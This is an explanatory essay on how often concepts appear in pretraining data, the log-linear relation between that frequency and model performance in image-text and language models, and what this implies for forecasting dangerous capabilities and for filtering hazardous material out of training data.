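# Pretraining concept frequency as a predictor of rare and dangerous capabilities

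## The argument from rare data to rare capabilities

Concept frequency is the number of examples in an AI model's pretraining data counted as containing a given concept. Researchers have found a log-linear relation between concept frequency and performance, in which performance on a concept rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern in models that connect images with text, and *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found a similar dependence when language models answer factual questions.

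If knowledge useful for weapons is scarce in the data, the relation between concept frequency and capability might help forecast when models will acquire that knowledge and show whether deleting the relevant text would prevent it. Developers have reason to want both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Forecasts of such abilities are poor. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a usable theory of when new capabilities appear "remains elusive". Counting documents takes far less compute than training a model, so even a rough forecast based on counts would be useful.

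### What happens in pretraining

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its parameters, which are set during training, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Fine-tuning is later training on additional data, which adapts the model to a particular task or makes it more useful in general.

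The argument concerns pretraining data because models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that support this, and add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training only brings them out in a usable form.

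Each appearance of a fact in the training data produces a small update to the model's parameters. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia explain that the expected update is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Updates for a rare fact are infrequent and vary a good deal, and updates from more common material often overwrite them. This explains why models know common things better than rare ones, but not why the relationship is logarithmic. That part of the argument rests on observation.

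### The logarithmic scale and the long tail

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The base-ten logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, so the step from 10 documents to 100 is as long as the step from 100,000 to a million. With *f* for a concept's frequency and *S* for a model's score on it, the log-linear relation is

*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*

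where *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase and *a* sets the height of the line. Suppose that both equal 10, a slope close to what Kandpal and colleagues found for one large model answering trivia questions. A concept that appears in 1,000 documents then scores 40. Reaching 50 takes another 9,000 documents, and reaching 60 takes 90,000 more on top of those.

Most concepts appear far less often than that. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, holds that a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank (Lestrade, 2017, *Unzipping Zipf's law*). The second most common word should therefore occur about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The law predicts about 35,000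 for "of" and 23,300 for "and", which is close for "of" but well too low for "and". Such misfits are common. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts and found that one version fitted more than 40 per cent of them.

According to Badhe and colleagues, facts on the web follow roughly the same pattern as words. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 concepts, the most common of which appears in a million documents, and that Zipf's law and the formula above hold exactly.

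| Rank of the concept | Documents that contain it | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 70 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 |

Only one per cent of concepts appear in 1,000 documents or more, yet they account for about 62 per cent of all appearances. The rarest 90,000 concepts, which are the large majority and form the long tail, each appear in fewer than 100 documents and together account for 19 per cent of appearances. Real datasets have a similar distribution. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts they looked for occurred at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets.

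"Rare" can refer to a proportion or to a count, and the log-linear relation concerns the count. As a dataset grows, a subject's count can rise while its proportion stays the same. A subject that takes up one document in a million appears in 1,000 documents if the corpus holds a billion, and in 10,000 if it holds ten billion, but its data share, the fraction of training tokens that comes from it, may not have changed.

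### Facts, skills and dangerous capabilities

Counting the documents that teach a model something is much harder for skills than for facts. A model that names Florence when asked where Dante was born has recalled a fact, and it is easy to search for pages that mention both Dante and Florence. A model that correctly completes "2534 + 7261 =" has probably used a skill, since memorising every possible sum of large numbers would be very inefficient, and it is much less clear which pages teach addition. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum as an example, though its theory puts facts and skills in one class. It calls the basic unit of what a model learns a quantum, which may retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill.

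Practical know-how lies between these. Badhe and colleagues distinguish declarative facts from procedural or tacit knowledge, such as a diagnostician's working habits, which people seldom write down in full. They also distinguish the recall of rare, context-specific knowledge from reasoning skills that a model learns from common patterns and applies to new cases.

A dangerous capability depends on what somebody could accomplish with the model's help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it could not rule out that the model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using weapons of mass destruction (quoted in O'Brien, Casper et al., *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The direct test is an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with the model and with, say, only the internet. The result depends on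 many facts and skills at once, and on the people, so a quiz cannot establish it. A high score on biology questions is evidence of a dangerous capability only if knowing the answers is most of what the task requires.

### Three premises, two conclusions

The argument runs as follows.

1. **Frequency.** A model's performance on a concept rises with the logarithm of the concept's frequency in the pretraining data.
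2. **Rarity.** Hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, is rare in that data.
3. **Recall.** A dangerous capability consists largely in recalling hazardous knowledge.
4. **Forecast.** Therefore counts of hazardous material can forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive.
5. **Deletion.** Therefore deleting the material before training prevents the capability.

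The frequency premise is that the number of times a concept appears in pretraining data predicts how well a model will score on it. The evidence comes mainly from work on images and trivia, and Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for other kinds of task. Applying the premise to hazardous subjects is an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one, because these subjects also require knowing facts.

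The rarity premise explains why the capability has not arrived already, and why the relevant data might be deleted without losing too much other knowledge. Badhe and colleagues place specialised technical knowledge in the long tail. But much of the relevant biology is dual-use science, research that serves medicine and could also serve a weapons programme. The data is rare if we count only explicit discussion of weapons, but not if we count all of virology, and deleting all of virology would remove a good deal of legitimate knowledge from the model.

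The argument depends most on the recall premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. If a model could work out what it needs from ordinary textbooks, counting or deleting the rare documents would do little to predict or reduce the danger. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the benign data that a filter lets through. They also point out that a model may be able to provide harmful information it doesn't know by searching the web, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use such information when it was in the prompt. However, human experts search for answers in their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, in which case ignorance would remain a handicap even for a model that can search. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

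The reasoning behind the forecast is clearest in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. They suppose that models learn quanta in order of decreasing frequency of use, that these frequencies follow a Zipfian power law, and that each quantum requires some minimum number of examples, τ. A fact that occurs in a proportion *p* of the examples appears about *Dp* times in a dataset of *D* examples. The model therefore learns it once *Dp* reaches τ, or *D* reaches τ/*p*. If τ is 100 and the fact appears in one document out of every hundred million, the dataset must hold ten billion documents. A forecaster can then use the growth rate of datasets to estimate when they will reach that size.

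A minimum number of occurrences for each fact is compatible with a smooth logarithmic line because, in the theory, smooth curves are averages over many small jumps. If the frequencies of the facts in a subject are spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in data brings an equal share of them above the minimum, so the average score rises by equal amounts. A forecaster still has to choose between predicting a single fact and predicting the average score, since a model would learn an indispensable fact abruptly while its score on the subject rose gradually. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also mentions rival accounts of what sets the order of learning, in which some skills depend on others, or broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Where those accounts hold, a model might not learn a skill with plenty of examples until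 it had learned a missing prerequisite, and a forecast based on frequency alone would predict the skill too early.

The case for deleting hazardous data needs less theory. If models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterward, the obvious remedy is to leave hazardous material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model that could not learn unsafe knowledge in pretraining will be much harder to turn to harmful use. They found that filtering the data sharply lowered performance in the filtered subject, as did Rathi and Radford.

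### Why the conclusions can pull apart

The law is much more useful for forecasting a capability than for removing it by deleting data. In the earlier example, a concept that appears in 1,000 documents scores 40. Deleting half of the documents lowers the score to 37, deleting 90 per cent lowers it to 30, and deleting 99 per cent, which leaves ten documents, still leaves a score of 20. Kandpal and colleagues remark that enlarging a dataset by a moderate factor, such as five, usually improves accuracy only a little, and by the same arithmetic, shrinking it by that factor usually lowers accuracy only a little. A gentle slope therefore means both that the capability arrives late and that partial deletion barely reduces it. Worse, a developer who removes 90 per cent of the material and then trains the next model on ten times as much data, with the same mix and the same filter, ends up with the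 original number of documents about the concept.

The log-linear relation cannot hold all the way down to zero, however, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and scores don't fall below chance. The curve has to flatten somewhere, and there may be a threshold frequency below which a model of a given size learns almost nothing about a body of facts. Deletion works if it pushes the material below that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 documents and a filter cuts the count from 500 to 50. The model then learns almost nothing. If the log-linear relation still held at 50 documents, the same filter would only lower the score from 37 to 27. Strong evidence for the relation at moderate frequencies therefore doesn't show that deletion works, because that depends on how the curve behaves near zero, where there are few examples to measure.

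The threshold may also change as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that sample-efficient models might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter mislabels, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, however, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in, filtering became more effective as models grew.

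## What it means to count a concept

The frequency *f* in the log-linear relation is an estimate, and its value depends on the counting method. A researcher has to decide what the concept is, what counts as an appearance of it, and which appearances could help a model with the test question. The datasets are too large for anyone to read, so researchers search them with software, which misses some real appearances and counts some false ones.

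### Images and captions

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets so that they could score a model on every concept they counted. In an image-classification test, the concepts are the class names, such as "tench" or "goldfish". In tests built on captions or prompts, they are the nouns, so "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat".

1. **Captions.** Software reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "hats" becomes "hat", and lists the captions that contain it. If a concept has several words, the software looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that appear on every list.
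2. **Images.** RAM++, a model that labels pictures, estimates the probability that each concept is present in each image. Udandarao and colleagues accepted a label if the probability was above 0.7, because lower thresholds let in more wrong pictures.
3. **Matching.** A pair adds to the count only if the concept is in both the caption and the image.

The caption step ignores word order, so a caption about a golden sunset and a black retriever would pass as "golden retriever". The image step should catch that mistake, but requiring both matches also loses genuine examples. RAM++ uses GPT-4's descriptions of each concept, which help it with synonyms, but a photograph of a dog captioned "my best friend" is still not counted because the caption has no word for the dog. Udandarao and colleagues accepted such losses to keep wrong pictures out.

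They needed both matches because captions often don't describe their pictures. They called a pair misaligned if its image and caption had no concept in common, and found that 5 to 36 per cent of pairs were misaligned, depending on the dataset. For four datasets they also judged 200 random pairs by hand.

| Dataset | Misaligned, by software | Misaligned, by hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
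| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The differences are no larger than expected with samples of 200, though similar totals don't prove that the software and the people picked the same pairs. YFCC-15M does worst because its captions come straight from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people tend to give context for a picture rather than describe what is in it.

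Counts of zero are the least trustworthy. Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because the software might have missed examples. Zero counts do seem informative in the smallest dataset, CC-3M, where one model scored 5 per cent on concepts with a count of zero and 14 per cent on those with counts of one to ten. But three models trained on LAION-400M scored about the same on both groups, with 47, 52 and 60 per cent on the zero-count concepts and 46, 52 and 59 per cent on those with counts of one to ten. Either the search missed examples in the larger dataset, or the models used related concepts to recognise ones they had never seen. Either possibility is a problem for a developer who deletes a subject and then relies on a count of zero to show that the model can't know it.

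### Documents that connect a question to its answer

For text, Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, in which software finds names in a document and matches each to an entry in a database, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" lead to the same entry. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both an entity from the question and an entity from the answer. Take the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with the accepted answers "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". The answer entity is the one that occurs most often among the accepted answers, which is Florence. The question entity is the one that appears most often in the same documents as Florence, which is Dante. If Dante appears in documents 3, 348 and 910, and Florence in documents 3, 348 and 1,032, the co-occurrence count is two. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero because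 they thought the linker had probably made an error.

A document that mentions both entities often doesn't state the relation between them, although the method assumes it probably does. Florence also exiled Dante, for example, and a page about the exile could mention both without saying where he was born. To measure how common this was, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 trivia questions and read one linked document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

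An error rate like this doesn't change the slope of a log-linear relation if it is the same for common and rare facts. If only a third of the counted documents state the fact, every count is three times too high, which shifts the whole line sideways by about half an order of magnitude. The error matters more for a threshold frequency, since a threshold of 100 counted documents would correspond to only about 33 informative ones. If the error rate differs between common and rare facts, the slope is wrong too. The check of 300 documents can't rule this out or show how many relevant documents the linker missed.

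Kandpal and colleagues also tried the simpler method of counting documents that mention a single entity, such as Florence or Dante. Over the full set of questions, accuracy rose with the count for either entity, but among questions with fewer than five co-occurrences, it rose with neither. This is probably because well-known entities appear alongside more of everything, so a count of one entity usually roughly tracks the co-occurrence count. When the co-occurrence count is always close to zero, there is little variation to track. Florence appears in an enormous number of documents, but that won't help a model learn where an obscure painter was born if only two of them connect the painter with the city. Similarly, thousands of documents may name a disease while hardly any state a particular fact about it, so counting the name would greatly overstate how often that fact appears.

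Entity linking also misses mentions, because writers don't keep repeating names. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that a writer may also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". They annotated English Wikipedia using hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference resolution, which works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Of the 400 million mentions they found, hyperlinks and entity linking can account for at most 318 million, so at least a fifth came from coreference alone. Their index gave better results than a string search for the name for 66 to 80 per cent of entities. More than 97 per cent of the passages it returned were correct, while for string search the figure fell as low as 27 per cent. However, they also found that models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly,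 which suggests that a passage about "the team" should get less weight than one that names the Buffalo Bills.

A more recent method checks whether each passage answers the question. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched a corpus of 97 million web documents, kept the top 100 results for each question, and looked for the answer in them. A language model then read the text around each match and discarded coincidences. For example, one question asked who had won the previous year's women's college basketball championship, and the answer, South Carolina, appeared in a report of another team's loss to South Carolina. This check lowered the share of questions with an apparent answer in the corpus from 73.9 to 66.2 per cent in one set and from 78.9 to 70.9 per cent in another. Because the search stops at 100 documents, the method can't distinguish a fact that appears in 100 documents from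 one that appears in 100,000, but it is well suited to the rare facts that matter for deletion.

### Counts during training, and proxies

All of these counts describe a finished dataset. A model halfway through training has been trained on only part of it, so explaining which facts it has learned by then requires counting only that part. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore kept running totals, for single entities and for pairs, up to each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. They combined the counts for different names of the same entity, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". Running totals let researchers compare the same fact in the same model at different frequencies, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different facts.

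Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers often count something else and hope it tracks the real frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of scholarly works on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. Their 24 topics ranged from school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, to climate change, with about 1.2 million. They couldn't check the proxy directly because they had no access to the training data of the models they tested. A topic with ten times as many papers repeats its main facts more often, but it also contains more facts, and Smith and colleagues assume that the frequency of any one fact rises more slowly than the number of papers. A tenfold increase in papers is therefore not the same as the tenfold increase in documents that Kandpal and colleagues measured for a single fact.

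Another common proxy is the number of people who view an entity's Wikipedia page. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) tested it against exact counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models, whose data is public. The test covered 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, half of them among the most frequent in the paper's sample and half among the least. The rank correlation between page views and counts, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.76 overall. Among the rare entities it was only 0.10, and for people and places it was practically zero. Correlations usually fall over a narrower range, but among the frequent entities the figure was still 0.41. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are nearly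 useless for ranking the obscure ones, which a forecaster interested in rare hazardous knowledge would need to do.

### How far one corpus can stand in for another

Counts from a public training corpus are a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five text corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora's counts. The lowest correlations involved Wikipedia, and those among the other four corpora were at least 0.94. For images, Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept counts of four datasets. They attribute the agreement to the datasets' common source, the internet. They think it also explains why Parashar and colleagues could use concept counts from one dataset's captions to roughly predict the performance of models trained on other datasets.

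This makes it possible to estimate counts for models whose data is secret. Kandpal and colleagues did so for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They counted documents in OpenWebText, a public corpus collected in a similar way to GPT-3's reported data, and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's dataset. Because the estimates were uncertain, they put the results in an appendix.

Such caution is reasonable because a correlation between two corpora shows whether they agree about which facts are more common, not how many documents about a fact each contains. Scaling a count from one corpus to the size of another assumes that the subject makes up the same share of both. Trivia questions tend to concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the high correlations are weak evidence about facts with only five. Among the image datasets, LAION-400M was by far the largest and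 agreed least with the rest, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.76, which weakens the case for extrapolating to the far larger datasets of current models. If a developer has deliberately removed a hazardous subject from its training data, public data will be most misleading about that subject.

When a model's parameters are public but its training data is not, it may be possible to estimate frequencies from the model itself. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model to predict how often a term, or a pair such as John Lennon and the Beatles, had appeared in the training data, using measurements of how a language model represents the relation internally. The predictor also worked on a second language model without any counts from that model's training data. Using it to estimate how much material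 on a hazardous subject a model was trained on would assume that it also works for technical material and very rare terms.

### Names, languages and procedures

So far a concept has been something with a name, but the same thing may have several names, and a model may answer a question correctly under one name and not another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta was a DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, a pseudonym of his. In a preliminary test of that model, changing the name changed whether the answer was right for 23.7 per cent of pairs. Spelling changes did less harm than aliases and abbreviations.

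A concept's frequency can be the count of a single name or the count of the thing under all its names. Nishida and colleagues found that each count helped to predict Pythia-12B's accuracy when they held the other constant, though only weakly (partial correlations of 0.14 for the thing and 0.07 for the name). For the names that Wikipedia uses as article titles, the count of the name added nothing. Counting the thing under all its names is therefore the better choice, but it overstates what a model can retrieve when given an unusual name. The comparison also leaves out the rarest cases, because they had to drop every name that the linker never found in the corpus. For Pythia, this left 4,284 of some 30,000 combinations of a fact and a name.

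Words with several meanings pose the opposite difficulty. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that some of their curves dip at high frequencies because of ambiguous words such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", and broad terms such as "dog", which cover many different pictures. These words have large counts, but only some of the occurrences counted concern the thing being tested.

Paraphrase is harder to handle than either. An informed reader can tell where Dante was born from a sentence saying that the poet who wrote the *Divine Comedy* came from the city of the Medici, but the sentence names neither Dante nor Florence. A string search will miss it, and an entity linker will probably record only the poem and the family. The language model that Gu and colleagues used as a checker would interpret the sentence correctly, but it is given only passages that contain the answer word for word.

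Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a multilingual model, but counted only the English part of its training data. This left out Italian pages that give Dante's birthplace, for example. Whether such pages should count depends on how well the model can use in English what it has read in Italian, which they did not study. If models do this well, English-only counts are too low, especially for subjects with much of their literature in other languages.

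It is unclear what to search for when a concept is a procedure with several steps. Restoring an old wooden table, for example, involves stripping the finish, repairing the joints, sanding, staining and sealing, and no single term names all of this. A search for documents that mention every step might find a few dozen, while a search for any of the steps would return millions, most of them about something else. Neither number is clearly the frequency of the skill, because a model might put the procedure together from pages that each explain one step. Udandarao and colleagues included some actions, such as brushing teeth, but each is a single recognisable scene, and they did not count combinations of concepts. Smith and colleagues say they did not test procedural knowledge. If a dangerous capability depends on a procedure, the knowledge could therefore look rare or common depending on whether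 the researcher counts whole procedures or single steps.

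## Log-linear scaling in image-text models

Udandarao and colleagues compared how often each of the 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data with how well models handled it. They tested ten versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, and 24 models that generate images from written prompts. The five public training datasets ranged from about 3 million to about 400 million image-caption pairs.

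### CLIP and zero-shot testing

A CLIP model has two parts. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts both parts so that each image's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

A model trained this way can sort pictures into categories that nobody specified during training. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To test CLIP on it, a researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model assigns each picture to the class whose text lies closest to it. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

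Researchers call this a zero-shot test because the model gets no labelled examples from ImageNet. Early work on zero-shot learning used a stricter definition, in which the test classes were entirely absent from the training data, as Udandarao and colleagues explain in their conference slides. Nobody could confirm this for CLIP because its training sets were too large to inspect. So a model that recognises goldfish zero-shot may have trained on thousands of captioned images of goldfish.

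Seventeen of the 27 tests were classification tasks like this one. Two were retrieval tasks, in which the model has to find the picture for a caption or the caption for a picture. The usual score is how often the right item is among the model's top ten. The remaining eight were sets of prompts for the image generators.

### The formula and the numbers

For classification, the log-linear relation is

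accuracy = *a* + *b* log₁₀(frequency)

and solving it for frequency gives

frequency = 10^((accuracy − *a*) / *b*)

Accuracy is now in the exponent, so every further *b* points of accuracy require ten times as many examples. "Exponentially more data" refers to this relationship, not to how fast datasets grow over time.

Udandarao and colleagues published average accuracies for concepts grouped by frequency. Four of the models below share the ViT-B-16 design but differ in training data. The fifth, ViT-L-14, has nearly three times as many parameters.

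| Training data and model | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy rises from left to right in every row, and the ten CLIP models gained an average of 6 to 10.5 points per tenfold increase in concept frequency. In nine of the ten, the step from the rarest group to the next was the smallest of the three. For ViT-L-14, the successive gains were 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points. The true curve may be flatter for rare concepts, or the counts may be too low at that end. A concept recorded as having five examples when it really had 500 would inflate the rarest group's accuracy. If the counts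 are too low, losing examples would reduce accuracy on a rare concept more than the table suggests.

The uneven steps also make extrapolation risky. Raising ViT-L-14 from 76.7 to 90 per cent would take about 180 times as many examples at its average slope, but about 30 times as many at the slope of its last step.

The rows differ even more than the columns. With one to ten examples of a concept, a ViT-B-16 model scored 12 per cent after training on CC-3M and 52 per cent after training on LAION-400M. The count may have missed some examples in the larger dataset, which would explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the dataset's other content, since a model that has learned a lot about birds needs few pictures to learn one more species. The value of *a* is therefore specific to a model and dataset, and a forecaster can't assume that the next model will reach 50 per cent at the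 same count as an earlier one.

The upward trend persisted when Udandarao and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts or the retrieval score, counted concepts in captions alone or images alone, or tested models trained with two modified versions of CLIP's method. They had no theory for why the line should be straight, and left open how its slope depends on model size.

The evidence from image generators is weaker. The main measure was an aesthetic score, a program's estimate of how attractive a picture is, which is a poor guide to whether the picture shows what was requested. The trend was slightly less pronounced than for CLIP, and existing human ratings gave inconsistent results. So Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study in which the image generator Stable Diffusion produced headshots of 360 public figures whose names varied in frequency in the training captions. Six volunteers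 judged the headshots' accuracy against real photographs. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of the name's frequency.

### Averages and single concepts

The paper's plots look tidier than the underlying data because Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency into bins, plotted each bin's average, and dropped bins with very few concepts. They reported positive, statistically significant correlations between log frequency and CLIP's performance.

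Averaging makes a correlation look much stronger because it cancels out most of the differences between concepts in the same bin. Suppose the correlation between log frequency and accuracy is only 0.3 across single concepts, so that frequency accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy. If each bin holds 100 concepts, the unexplained variation shrinks by a factor of 100, and the correlation between the bins' averages is about 0.95. The higher correlation would be the right one to use when forecasting the average score on a subject, and the lower one when forecasting accuracy on a single fact.

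The spread is widest among the most common concepts. For models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, average accuracy even dips among concepts with more than 10,000 examples, though this matters little for rare knowledge. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the dip to ambiguous and broad terms, but they based this on reading through the list of common concepts and did not test it by, for example, removing the ambiguous words and refitting the line. A later study, *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), sorted the ImageNet classes into 25 bins of 40 and also found lower scores for some common classes.

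### Near copies and synthetic data

Models might do better on common concepts because they have seen near copies of the test images. A dataset with many photographs of goldfish, for example, is likely to contain some that are nearly identical to those in the test. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images and examined a CLIP model trained on the other 150 million. Its performance was substantially lower but still rose log-linearly with frequency, so near copies evidently help a model but don't explain the trend. The check is strictest for ImageNet, because the researchers ranked training images by their similarity to ImageNet's pictures, and near copies of images from other tests could have remained.

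Udandarao and colleagues also tested whether the trend comes from some peculiarity of web data, such as the quality of its captions. They repeated the analysis on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images with artificial captions and a deliberately different mix of concepts. The trend appeared there too, so it doesn't depend on real photographs or human-written captions. However, the mix was less even than its designers intended. Udandarao and colleagues note that datasets designed to be balanced still end up with a long tail, because some concepts appear under several names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", and others appear in pictures of something else, as trees do in pictures of woodpeckers.

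Neither experiment separates frequency from difficulty. Rare concepts include many species of bird and models of aircraft that are hard to tell apart, and a model might do badly on them even with plenty of examples. Artificial images could make this worse, since image generators often draw unusual things wrongly, so the pictures of rare concepts may be poor as well as few. A better test would keep the concept fixed and change only the number of examples.

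### Let It Wag!

To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including the black rosy finch, the Beechcraft 1900 aircraft, isopods and eggnog. Half of the concepts had fewer than 98 matched examples among the dataset's 400 million image-text pairs. The test has 130,000 images with hand-checked labels. To limit overlap with training data, the researchers searched only for images from after January 2023.

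All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. These six give an idea of the range.

| Training data and model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---:|---:|
| CC-3M, RN50 | 20.1% | 3.7% |
| CommonPool, ViT-B-16 | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-B-32 | 66.6% | 41.8% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG-14 | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| DataComp-DFN, ViT-H-14 | 83.4% | 71.9% |

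In the paper's full results, the drop ranges from 11.5 to 36.8 points and exceeds 20 points for 26 of the 40 models, so the main text's figure of up to 20 points is too low.

Stronger models narrow the gap. Among the high-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet went with 1.58 additional points on Let It Wag! The two LAION-2B models in the table follow the same pattern. They had the same training data, but the larger one scored 13.5 points higher on ImageNet and almost 22 points higher on the rare concepts. Part of the difference between these gains is a ceiling effect, because a model has more room to improve from 42 per cent than from 67. Even so, the larger model learned considerably more from the same number of examples.

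The gap does not cleanly measure the effect of frequency, because the two tests also differ in difficulty. The scores themselves are more informative for a developer who hopes that a model will not learn concepts that are rare in its training data. After training on LAION-400M, where a typical concept on the test had about a hundred matched examples, ViT-L-14 classified 46.6 per cent of the pictures correctly. Guessing among 290 classes would have given 0.3 per cent. The model did worse on rare concepts, but it had clearly learned many of them.

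Image generators also did worse on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues generated pictures of the 25 rarest concepts and of 25 common ones, and searched a gallery of real photographs for the closest match to each picture. The match showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts, depending on the generator.

### More data for the same concept

*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on frequency at about the same time. The researchers counted concepts only in captions. They used a language model to list synonyms for each concept, searched the captions for all of them, and used another language model to discard captions that meant something else, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers. In each of nine tests, they compared the rarest fifth of the classes with the rest, using models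 of the same design trained on two datasets.

| Training data | Rarest fifth of classes | Other classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAION-400M | 52.5% | 65.7% |
| LAION-2B | 58.4% | 68.6% |

These figures allow a rough check on whether differences between concepts predict what happens when a dataset grows. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M. In Udandarao and colleagues' results, models of this design gained about 6.2 points per tenfold increase in concept frequency, which implies 4.3 points for a fivefold increase. The rarest classes gained 5.9 points and the others 2.9, for an average of 3.5 across all classes. The two papers used different sets of tests, so this agreement is only approximate, but it suggests the slope has some predictive value.

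Parashar and colleagues also varied the name of a concept while keeping the model and the pictures the same. They replaced the official class name in the prompt with the synonym most common in the training captions, so that "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as frequent. Average accuracy over eight tests rose from 62.6 to 66.0 per cent, and accuracy on a test of flowers rose from 68.0 to 76.6 per cent. The difficulty of the pictures can't explain these gains, but some of the improvement may have come from the new names being clearer rather than more common. When asked for a "thorn apple", DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, added thorns to the flower, and another generator drew an apple with thorns. Both drew the flower correctly when the prompt said "datura", so they had learned what the plant looks like, but a test that used only its rarer name would have missed this.

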